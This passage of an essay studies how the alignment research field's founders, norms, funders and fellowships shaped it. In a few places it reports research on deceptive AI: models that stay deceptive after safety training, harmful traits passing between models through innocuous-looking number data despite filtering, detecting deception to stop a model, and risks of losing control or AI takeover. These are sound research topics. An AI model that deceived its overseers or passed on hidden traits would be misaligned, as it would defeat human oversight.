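Employers have another reason to hesitate over juniors. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions and direct AI systems. They found that experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone else has to rewrite it. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS held these interviews in late 2025, around when progress on Jaffe and Sherburn's test sped up,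 so the change may come sooner than employers expected.

People usually learn to judge research by doing it, often starting with the tasks that AI now does. If organisations stop training juniors and AI progress slows, they will have too few people who can check AI's work. Fellowships could spend less time on writing code and more on choosing questions, designing tests and finding errors in AI-written results. MATS has started to assess research judgement in its winter 2027 applications.

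It also matters which kind of research AI speeds up first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a hopeful case in which AI labour greatly speeds up safety research while capability research is still limited by computing power. A few people directing many AI systems could then solve the main safety problems in time. METR's findings at Anthropic are discouraging because AI labour is already speeding up capability research, and more computing power does not explain the speedup.

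Experienced engineers, scientists and managers are the safest people to recruit now, since they could be useful within months and would still be useful if progress slowed. But organisations would have to hire them much faster than they do today, because an eight-month hiring process would use up most of the time that remains in Mowshowitz's extrapolation. Training students makes more sense if AI takes longer to develop.

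## How do the first members of a young field shape it?

The first members of a field choose its problems before many other people are there to disagree. A founder effect is their lasting influence on the field's beliefs, habits and choice of problems. Every member of a group of ten has some influence, but that influence may not last once the field has a thousand members, most of whom never met the founders. Since the 1960s, sociologists have studied whether founders' influence lasts, mainly in businesses and established sciences.

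### Why organisations keep their original form

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations take on features that suit the time of their founding and then tend to keep them. Organisation theorists call this imprinting, after the way a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees.

Stinchcombe's essay, reprinted in 1986 as *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, uses the building trade as its example. Before the industrial revolution, the urban construction industry in Europe already had specialised craftsmen, subcontractors, craft unions and contracts with customers. This arrangement needed dense towns, courts that enforced contracts, workers free to change employers, and guilds that trained people outside their families. It has lasted beyond the conditions in which it arose, partly because it still suits the work of building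 and partly because of tradition and vested interests.

Organisations from the same period and region are unusually similar, according to *Imprinting* in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management. But the similarity alone can't show whether they kept their original form out of habit or because it still worked, the two reasons Stinchcombe gives.

Imprinting depends as much on circumstances as on people. Whoever its founders are, a research field that starts without university posts has to find other employers and other places to publish. It may still rely on those employers and outlets long after universities begin to hire.

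### How an early reputation grows

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that someone less famous made independently. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have are given more. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he admitted that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been a co-author.

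Credit also brings resources, a process Merton called cumulative advantage. Research centres with a record of success receive more money, and their prestige attracts promising students, who produce more successes. Six American universities trained 22% of doctoral graduates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of those who later won a Nobel Prize. Some of that gap must come from the students, since the most able tended to choose those universities.

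Established researchers' taste in problems may be the most important thing they pass on in a young field. Nearly all the laureates stressed that finding an important problem mattered as much as solving one, and they typically said they had learned to find such problems from the people who trained them. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked under another prizewinner when they were young. Merton thought that this personal influence often developed into a school of thought or a research institute, sometimes after the teacher's death.

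Scientists also use names to decide what deserves their attention. The British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh because his name had come off the manuscript and the committee took it for the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found it had merit.

Anecdotes and interviews with prizewinners can't show how large the effect is. Merton later cited a better study, in which Stephen Cole compared physics papers of roughly equal quality and found that those by better-known authors won recognition sooner. But Cole measured quality by later citations, which an author's reputation probably also increases.

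Cumulative advantage has limits, too. Despite their wealth, prestige and long head start, Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller University together had only about a third of America's laureates. Merton concluded that gaps between the successful and the rest widen only until other processes limit them.

### What a new scientific movement needs

Reputation is little help to founders whom other scientists ignore. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) treats new fields and schools of thought as a kind of social movement, in which people organise to change what researchers study. Such a movement is political even when its subject is not, because it competes with existing fields for posts, money and attention.

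Frickel and Gross propose four conditions that help a movement emerge and succeed:

- High-status researchers are unhappy with the prevailing ideas.
- The movement has access to funding, jobs and prestige.
- Members have places where they can meet potential recruits regularly.
- They present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already working in the field.

Early members of a field can influence later ones in several ways. Those who control funding decide which jobs exist, and the organisers of a summer school or student group decide what recruits read first. A description of the problem that persuades the first hundred outsiders will probably end up in the introductory course.

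In Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), published by MIRI, Frickel says he thinks good ideas are necessary in science but win only when their supporters build networks and alliances. He calls it largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He also acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because most work on the theory of intellectual movements consists of case studies, which describe one movement in detail but can't show how common a pattern is. He wanted researchers to compare movements across disciplines and countries. The theory is useful for identifying where founders might have influence, but it doesn't estimate how strong that influence is or how long it lasts.

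### What happened when leading scientists died

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this in the life sciences. The study began with 12,935 elite researchers, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

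To define each star's field, the economists took every paper on which the star was senior author in the last five years of life and used a PubMed algorithm to find articles on similar topics. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, but not citations or collaborations. They counted each set of related articles as one subfield. These subfields were narrow, with an average of about 76 articles when the star died.

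This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. The team matched them with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive, based on the journal and year of the original paper, its citations and number of authors, and the star's age. They compared how output changed in the two groups after the death. Output had followed similar trends in both groups until then, which is a good reason to attribute the later difference to the death. The main results also held for sudden deaths, which nobody could have prepared for.

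| Papers in the subfield | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| All papers | +5%, but uncertain |
| By the star's past co-authors | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, among the 1% most cited | +38% |

Excluding the star's own papers, the total number of papers seems to have risen slightly despite the steep fall among co-authors, because co-authors had written only about 11% of them. A 21% fall in their output removes about 2% of the total, and a 9% rise in everyone else's adds about 8%.

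Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's mainstream questions but cited more recent work and more work from elsewhere. They seldom overturned what was already known, and Azoulay and colleagues describe many small changes in direction.

### Did the stars keep outsiders out?

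Few of the stars had the formal power to keep outsiders out of their fields. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a prominent figure. In line with this, outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-average citations, and by a statistically uncertain 4% after the death of a less-cited one.

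The star's colleagues may have been more active gatekeepers than the star. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders published 14% more papers after the star's death where few of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but there was no clear increase where more of them had. Outsiders also seemed to enter a subfield less often when its researchers mostly worked with one another or agreed closely on questions and methods. These comparisons are only correlations, several of the differences could be due to chance, and nobody observed a panel member turning down an outsider to protect a dead colleague's ideas.

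The study also can't show that science as a whole gained from the deaths. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may help a field in its early years, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results.

A leading scientist in an established speciality also differs from the founder of a new field. Biomedical researchers have thousands of subfields to move between and one dominant public funder. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive equipment, and they leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. Both points matter for alignment, where much of the work takes place inside companies that own the largest models and the computers to run them. The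 study is therefore good evidence that prominent people can discourage newcomers with different ideas, but a poor basis for estimating how much this happens in alignment.

### How fast does an early lead fade?

A simple model shows how growth gradually reduces the founders' influence. Suppose nine of a field's ten founders work on research agenda A and one works on agenda B, and neither agenda has a lasting advantage. Most newcomers join each agenda with a probability equal to its current share of the field, as if each copied a member picked at random. The remaining fraction, e, choose independently, and half of them choose A.

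If e is 0.2, the eleventh member joins A with this probability:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

This is lower than A's present share of 0.9, so the share tends to fall. It falls more slowly as the field grows, because one person makes less difference to a group of 500 than to a group of ten. Each doubling of the field cuts A's lead over an even split by the same proportion, about 13% when e is 0.2. If G is the number of times larger the field has become, A's average share is roughly:

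Share of A = 0.5 + 0.4 × G^(−e)

The 0.4 is A's initial lead, 0.9 minus 0.5. Suppose the field grows 100-fold, from ten people to 1,000. If e is 0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16, and A has about 66%. If e is 0.5, the lead shrinks to 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, and A has 54%.

| Fraction choosing independently (e) | A's share after 10-fold growth | After 100-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth |
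|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 75% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 66% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 54% | 51% |
| 1 | 54% | 50% | 50% |

Even a few independent newcomers eventually erode the lead, but this can take a long time. When e is 0.5, the field has to grow fourfold to halve the lead. When e is 0.2, it has to grow 32-fold, which takes about 16 years at 25% a year, Kidd's estimate of how fast the number of alignment researchers is growing.

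The model also shows why popularity can be weak evidence that an agenda is good. In the field of 1,000 with e at 0.2, about 660 people work on A. Nine of them are founders, about 99 chose A on its merits, and the other 550 or so followed someone else. An observer would see a clear majority for A, 660 to 340, even though the newcomers who judged for themselves were evenly divided.

Real newcomers are probably more likely to follow whoever is famous, well funded or offering a place than to copy a random member, so the larger agenda may attract more than its proportional share. Suppose the pull of each agenda is proportional to the square of its share. Then, when A has 90% of the field, about 99% of copiers join it. With e still at 0.2, A's share settles at around 89%, however large the field becomes. Whether a founder effect fades therefore depends on how newcomers copy, which nobody has measured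 in alignment.

The value of e isn't necessarily fixed either. The Azoulay study suggests that prominent researchers deter people who would bring different ideas, which would keep e low while the founders remain prominent. An influx of people from other fields would raise it.

Most seriously, the model leaves out research itself. Neither agenda ever produces a breakthrough or reaches a dead end, and nobody switches from one to the other. In practice, a striking result can attract half a field within a few years, and a funder can move people just as quickly by offering grants for one topic. The model also doesn't allow newcomers to invent a third agenda. High turnover would weaken the founders' influence faster than the formula implies, because newcomers would replace people who had already chosen an agenda.

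### Were the founders influential, or just right?

An agenda may remain popular because the founders chose it or because it is the best one available. Suppose all newcomers choose independently and 66% of them prefer agenda A on its merits. After 100-fold growth, A has 66% of the field, the same share as when only a fifth of newcomers chose independently and that fifth split evenly. A final headcount therefore can't show which of the two explanations is right.

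Both explanations can be true. Founders may have chosen the right problem and still owe most of their following to their reputation. If there is a founder effect, an agenda's popularity is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems, but the agenda may still be right.

One way to test for a founder effect is to look at people who reached the subject without much contact with the founders, such as researchers in another country or an unconnected discipline. If they choose the same problems in similar proportions, the founders probably chose the right problems, or at least ones that other researchers also find attractive. If they divide evenly between problems while the rest of the field favours one of them, that points to a founder effect. Such people are hard to find, because most researchers have read the founders' work or something based on it.

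Comparing local groups would avoid part of this problem. An agenda has much the same merits at every university, so if groups still favour their first organiser's preferred topic years after that person left, the organiser is the likely cause. A researcher would have to rule out the possibility that students chose the university because they already liked the topic.

Reputation is easier to test by experiment. Reviewers could be randomly assigned to rate the same research proposals with or without the names attached. The difference in ratings would measure how much the founders' names add. A similar comparison happened by accident when Rayleigh's name was missing from a paper. In a small field, however, many reviewers would recognise a founder's ideas without the name.

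Departures offer a natural experiment. Retirements and career changes would work as well as deaths if their timing were unrelated to how the research was going. A young field has few departures, so the results would be much less certain than those from 452 deaths.

The most direct test of whether researchers still have good reasons for their choice of agenda is how they respond to results. If people work on agenda A because it is promising, they should start to leave when its main predictions fail, and people working on agenda B should move to A when A succeeds. If A keeps its share of researchers whatever the results, habit or loyalty is a better explanation. To use this test, researchers would have to write down in advance which results would count against their agenda, because it is easy to explain away a failure afterwards.

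## Which norms did alignment research take from its first members?

Few of the people who started alignment research were academic computer scientists. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, founded the institute that became MIRI. Its original aim was to build a superhuman AI, but it later concentrated on making one safe. Yudkowsky argued in essays, read mostly on LessWrong, that an AI able to improve itself could escape human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the concern into academic philosophy. According to Transformer, his 2003 paper popularised the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys everything else in the process. Effective altruists contributed money and the moral argument that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else because so many future lives depend on it.

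Machine-learning researchers then began to study these worries with experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and others, set out five problems, including how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward and how to supervise work that takes people a long time to check. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano helped to develop both reinforcement learning from human feedback and debate. He worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

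### How does the field pass on its habits?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues tried to answer this question in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the academic critique cited earlier on career advising. They treat the overlapping circles around effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as a single community with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They use qualitative methods to trace how forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the community. For example, a computer science student might read *Superintelligence* in a student group, take a job at an AI company because of it, and then read safety papers on the community's forums.

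Ahmed and colleagues mainly criticise the way these mechanisms reinforce one another. Forecasts of danger give people a moral reason to join, and those who join write the next forecasts and papers. Members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas continue to reach policymakers despite criticism. The description is convincing, but Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth. Most young sciences also have their own meeting places, funders and favourite questions, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed.

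Two prize contests are evidence against the charge that funders pay only for agreement. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. FTX went bankrupt during the contest, and Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the fund was very unlikely to pay. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest the next year and received 135 entries. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) invited further challenges to the views behind Open Philanthropy's grants. But the contests still drew people towards the funders' own questions, mainly when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

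### What do safety experts regret?

Many of the harshest criticisms come from inside the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean of the research group FAR.AI interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each whether the community had made any big mistakes. Their main answers follow.

| Mistake | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
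| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with outsiders | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring to a few leaders | 4 |
| Neglecting the public and policy | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |

Each number is a minimum, because McLean didn't ask everyone about every topic. McLean chose people partly for their seniority and range of opinion, and all of them accepted that AI might be an existential risk. Several of the criticisms were aimed at MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available.

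The most common complaint is that Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned about ideal agents, and that some of their conclusions fit today's systems poorly. The field has since largely given up this habit. Alex Turner objected to Bostrom's claim that an AI trained by reinforcement learning would come to seek reward for its own sake. Turner thinks this may happen to some systems but doesn't follow from the method. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, defended the early theorists because they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought that by 2023 the best work was all empirical. One would expect that change if the founders had preferred theory more because of their circumstances than out of loyalty to it.

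### Is existential risk still the central concern?

The founders' concern with extinction has lasted much better than their methods. Seven of McLean's experts thought a takeover by a misaligned AI was at least a plausible route to catastrophe, and only two explicitly disagreed.

According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), most researchers would probably agree that AI safety covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, but in practice they often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Yet *Concrete Problems* dealt with harmful behaviour that results from poor design, which could include a biased hiring program as well as a rogue superintelligence. The narrower focus therefore probably owes more to why people joined the field than to its technical agenda.

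Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt the broad definition in practice and judge every project on its merits. This might bring more kinds of experts into policy discussions, but it would do less to change what people work on. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will rank it above biased hiring software under any definition.

People who study the harms of present systems mostly belong to a separate field, AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45% used only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were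 within one field. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

The 83.1% figure needs careful interpretation. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', were within their own field. If there were 100 collaborations within safety, these percentages would imply 36 between the fields and 77 within ethics.

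(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

This reproduces the published total exactly, so the calculation has no separate category for authors who work on both subjects. But 51% of the authors in the network had used both sets of keywords, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one side. The split among the rest is still large, because random pairing would put only about 51% of collaborations within a field, but it describes only the people who work on one subject in a community where many work on both.

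The conference data also leave out forum posts and preprints, where much of the more speculative alignment work appears. Including them would probably make the fields look further apart.

Researchers on the two sides disagree about priorities as well as methods. Ethics researchers argue that speculation about future catastrophes diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers reply that a demand for justice is hard to translate into a change in how a model works. But Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told McLean that the two sides often want the same things, such as independent audits and tests that a system must pass before release. He said that preventing a language model from writing toxic text is also a good test of alignment methods.

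Extinction remains a central concern of the field, only partly because of the founders' influence. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton came to share that concern after seeing what new models could do. The founders' connection with effective altruism has become a liability. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that opponents were trying to discredit anyone associated with AI safety, and that effective altruism was their main target.

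### Why did researchers publish on forums?

Until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject, so its researchers had little reason to write for academic journals. They posted on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they could get detailed comments within days. Transformer reports that even professional alignment researchers must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, before they can join the Alignment Forum.

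In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gives a better reason, which is that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and a new model can make a result obsolete in that time. Peer review in computer science also has serious faults. For example, some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

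Publishing on forums also has drawbacks. Two of McLean's experts said that because of it, the field gets less scrutiny and misses talented people elsewhere in AI. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering published methods. A 2025 paper compared research on scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims, with attempts some 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted their animals to succeed and read too much into the animals' behavior. The paper warned that a close-knit group of people who expect AI to go rogue could make a similar mistake.

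This norm has weakened. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 conference papers that used only safety keywords, although these cover topics well beyond alignment. Computer science students now compete to work on safety. But LessWrong posts were still the most common kind of publication among the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024. The habits of alignment researchers and academics in AI are now more alike partly because most machine-learning researchers share preprints long before any conference.

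People in the field have stayed close together. Most work around San Francisco or London, and many share homes, friends and partners. Transformer calls the community small and homogeneous but gives no figures for sex, ethnicity or social background, so the claim is hard to assess beyond geography. Hiring keeps the community small. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that when he was choosing people for a new team, it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspects that some rationalists also kept the group small on purpose so they could work only with people who thought like them.

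### What happened to caution about sharing ideas?

Researchers at MIRI kept some of their results secret because they feared that an insight into how intelligence works would help companies build more powerful AI, and that excitement about it would attract more investment. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, told McLean that some safety researchers had taken this too far. She thought secrecy was a sign of weak research, because people who hide their results get little criticism and a really impressive result is hard to keep quiet about. Her first reason is right, but the second is unfair to people with strong self-control. Gleave agreed that excitement about AI had done harm but still thought many groups should be less secretive.

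Outside the labs, this norm has mostly disappeared. Fellowships now encourage newcomers to publish, and the best-known independent groups release their findings about dangerous behaviour. Inside the labs, researchers are less free to publish than they were, but mainly for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened their publication rules from about 2022, when they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that colleagues avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. Another said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

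MIRI's researchers were afraid of telling the labs too much, but many safety researchers now worry that the labs don't disclose enough to outsiders. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join the evaluation group METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and calls for mandatory reports of incidents and near misses.

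### Are forecasts a tool or a habit?

The founders' argument depends on predictions, since nobody can observe a superintelligence. Forecasting became part of the field's culture, and its members commonly ask one another when they expect human-level AI and how likely they think catastrophe is. In April 2024, according to McLean, the median date for human-level AI was 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 on the prediction market Manifold. It was 2047 in a survey of 1,714 AI researchers. The questions weren't identical, but AI has since improved much faster than the survey's median implied.

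In the podcast interview *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, Ahmed describes a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, and traces much of this to American fear that China will build superhuman AI first. A debate among effective altruists, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, offers some support for her view. A defender of forecasting said that putting numbers on beliefs helps weed out bad models of the world, but also that forecasts can make the importance of AI safety work more apparent, which helps with recruitment. However, forecasts that attract recruits can still be right, and the fast progress since 2022 explains today's urgency better than anything the community does to reinforce it.

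The field still relies on forecasts, probably more than ever. After METR reported in November 2026 on how quickly AI research was accelerating, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario. Christiano wrote of a "material risk" of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agrees in *AI #194* that the risk is real but thinks many people changed their forecasts too much. He also expects critics to declare the field discredited if nothing dramatic happens in 2027. They would be mistaken, because even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated, half of events happen after the median date. But a community that recruits people by citing predicted dates will find this hard to explain to them.

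### How strong is the preference for working from the inside?

An insider strategy seeks change through lab jobs, government posts and expert advice. Daniel Filan, one of McLean's experts, said the AI safety community mostly tries to influence AI companies from within, whereas environmentalists mostly protest against oil companies from outside. He wasn't sure which approach works better.

Three of the experts thought the field had neglected the public and policy for too long. Jamie Bernardi blamed the rationalists' mistrust of governments and their low expectations of cooperation. Elmore thought technical people had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was the work they enjoyed. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI, worried instead that a community will look to outsiders as though it wants power if it raises large sums, seeks posts in companies and governments, favours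 its own members for jobs and keeps secrets. He recommended openness, because outsiders can check what people publish but not their motives.

This preference has weakened considerably since those interviews. MIRI itself now campaigns in public. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Many people in AI policy still work through expert advice and private meetings, but far fewer now see public pressure as a distraction.

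### The case for working at a lab

Willingness to work at the labs, which follows from the insider strategy, has had the largest consequences of these norms. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of McLean's experts thought the existence of these companies was probably bad for the world. Filan compared the situation to finding that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI, because ChatGPT had made politicians pay attention to AI.

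In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes an unusually detailed case for joining a lab, written when he took a job shaping the character of Anthropic's AI models. He starts from views that might seem to rule the job out. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and supports a global halt until people understand much better how to do so.

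A halt to AI development only gives people time, and somebody has to use that time to make AI safe. Carlsmith argues that a lab can do things that outsiders can't, such as testing safety methods on the most advanced models, showing regulators what good practice looks like and releasing credible evidence of danger. He thinks the world is better with Anthropic than without it, though he isn't certain. He says a particular safety job there could still do more good than harm even if he is wrong about the company.

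Carlsmith also responds to the usual objections to joining Anthropic. He negotiated the right to publish his own views on AI without the company's approval, except on his work there. He admits that colleagues may influence his thinking and that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and he accepts both drawbacks. His weakest answer concerns money. He planned to accept company shares, at least at first, even though shareholders could lose a fortune if Anthropic dropped out of the AI race. Commenters pointed out that people are poor judges of their own bias. An Anthropic employee replied that friends, status and a secure job probably distorted his judgement more than his shares did. If so, turning down the shares would remove only a small part of the bias.

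### Coxon, Bengio and the case for leaving

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026. He mainly criticized a belief that keeps many people at Anthropic: that they have to build superintelligence first because nobody else will act responsibly. According to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development.

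Safety researchers had left before. Two leading members of OpenAI's Superalignment team quit in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, saying that its safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). In September, for the first time, senior colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what Coxon said, and their statements carried weight because they still worked at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considers the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that researchers can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour and have no reliable way to align them.

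In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio asks safety-minded staff to quit. He grants that they have information and resources that nobody outside has, but argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejects the argument that a less responsible company or China would otherwise build such systems first, because he thinks no company, and neither the US nor China, is ready to build them safely. Staff who leave could go to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, which had just secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. That makes his proposal more practical, but it also gives him an interest in persuading people to leave.

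Bengio's rejection of the race argument is less conclusive than it sounds. If nobody can build superintelligence safely, it would be best for everyone to stop, but one researcher's resignation doesn't make anyone else stop. The resignation matters because of how it affects the company, the public and what the researcher does next.

How a departure affects the company depends on who fills the post. Suppose a safety researcher does 10 units of good at a lab and a replacement would do 8. Leaving then loses 2 units, so any outside job that does more than 2 units of good is an improvement. If nobody suitable would take the post, leaving loses all 10. If the researcher's work mainly helps the company release dangerous models sooner, a good replacement would do nearly as much damage, so leaving prevents little of it. The case for leaving is therefore strongest for people who are easy to replace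 and have something useful to do elsewhere, and weakest for those with rare skills or real authority. Coxon worked on training models, not on making them safe, so his departure is a poor guide for safety staff.

Work inside AI companies can have real effects. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short in the company's alignment tests. That decision required staff who could run the tests and managers who would listen. But employees have influence only as long as their employer tolerates them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, in simultaneous meetings, and gave each a different reason. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the company later referred to a larger breach of trust but wouldn't say exactly what it was.

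Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which has long sent people to lab jobs. In a sign of change, he now urges lab staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public. He thinks this works because companies fear losing talented people. In one recent case, Anthropic had privately circulated a draft law under which only the US Commerce Secretary, acting through a single court, would have federal authority to halt dangerous training. After public criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, though Wiblin considers the promised changes too small.

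Many alignment researchers still work at labs, and the labs continue to recruit them, but the assumption that a safety job there is good by default has weakened. Benton's move to METR shows one way a lab researcher can use their knowledge from outside the labs. However, METR can examine only what the companies agree to show it, and it needs people inside them who are willing to show it more.

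## Who decides what new alignment researchers work on?

Newcomers to alignment usually choose from problems that someone else has already picked. SPAR, the part-time programme with remote mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. Each had a mentor and a description, and applicants mainly decided which to join. In one project, two researchers at Berkeley proposed to find internal signs of deception in an AI model and use them to stop the model before it acts.

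MATS fellows have more say because they develop a research direction with their mentor, though the mentor's own work still limits the choice. In the OpenAI safety team's MATS stream, most fellows work on something that fits a mentor's current research, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. The main areas are AI control, interpretability, resistance to manipulation, security, and supervising AI on work that people can't easily check.

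Working on a mentor's topic helps newcomers, because they rarely know which questions are still open and mentors notice mistakes much sooner in their own area. But it means that what new researchers work on depends on whom programmes such as MATS accept as mentors.

Labs set the topics more directly in their own fellowships. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's external fellowship prioritizes seven areas, including safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, and prefers empirical work. Fellows have under five months to produce a substantial output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so anyone who wants to study how a model changes during training has to use a model from elsewhere. Anthropic has given applicants examples of earlier research in each of its areas of interest, such as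 a paper on models that stay deceptive after safety training.

Working on a lab's questions can still lead to surprising results. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data, but only when both models came from the same base model.

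### What do the fellowships' project lists show?

Pranjal Garg read many lists of research projects while applying for research posts, and came to see each project as a bet by a senior researcher. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026), published in December, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had made public and labelled each with its research themes. The first theme in the results is mechanistic interpretability, which traces a network's calculations step by step.

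Project lists are a good record of what mentors offer but a worse guide to what fellows end up doing, because one MATS stream can take several people and some listed projects may attract nobody suitable. A theme can also appear often even if few projects are mainly about it, because one project can have several labels. SPAR, for example, labels the Berkeley project on deception as alignment, control and mechanistic interpretability.

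The programmes also differ in scope. SPAR added biosecurity in spring 2026 and now accepts any project meant to make the arrival of very powerful AI go well, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, covers governance and biological risks as well as technical safety. Most of its fellows write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, so its mentors have to offer questions that a newcomer can answer in about two months.

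### How do funders influence the choice of topic?

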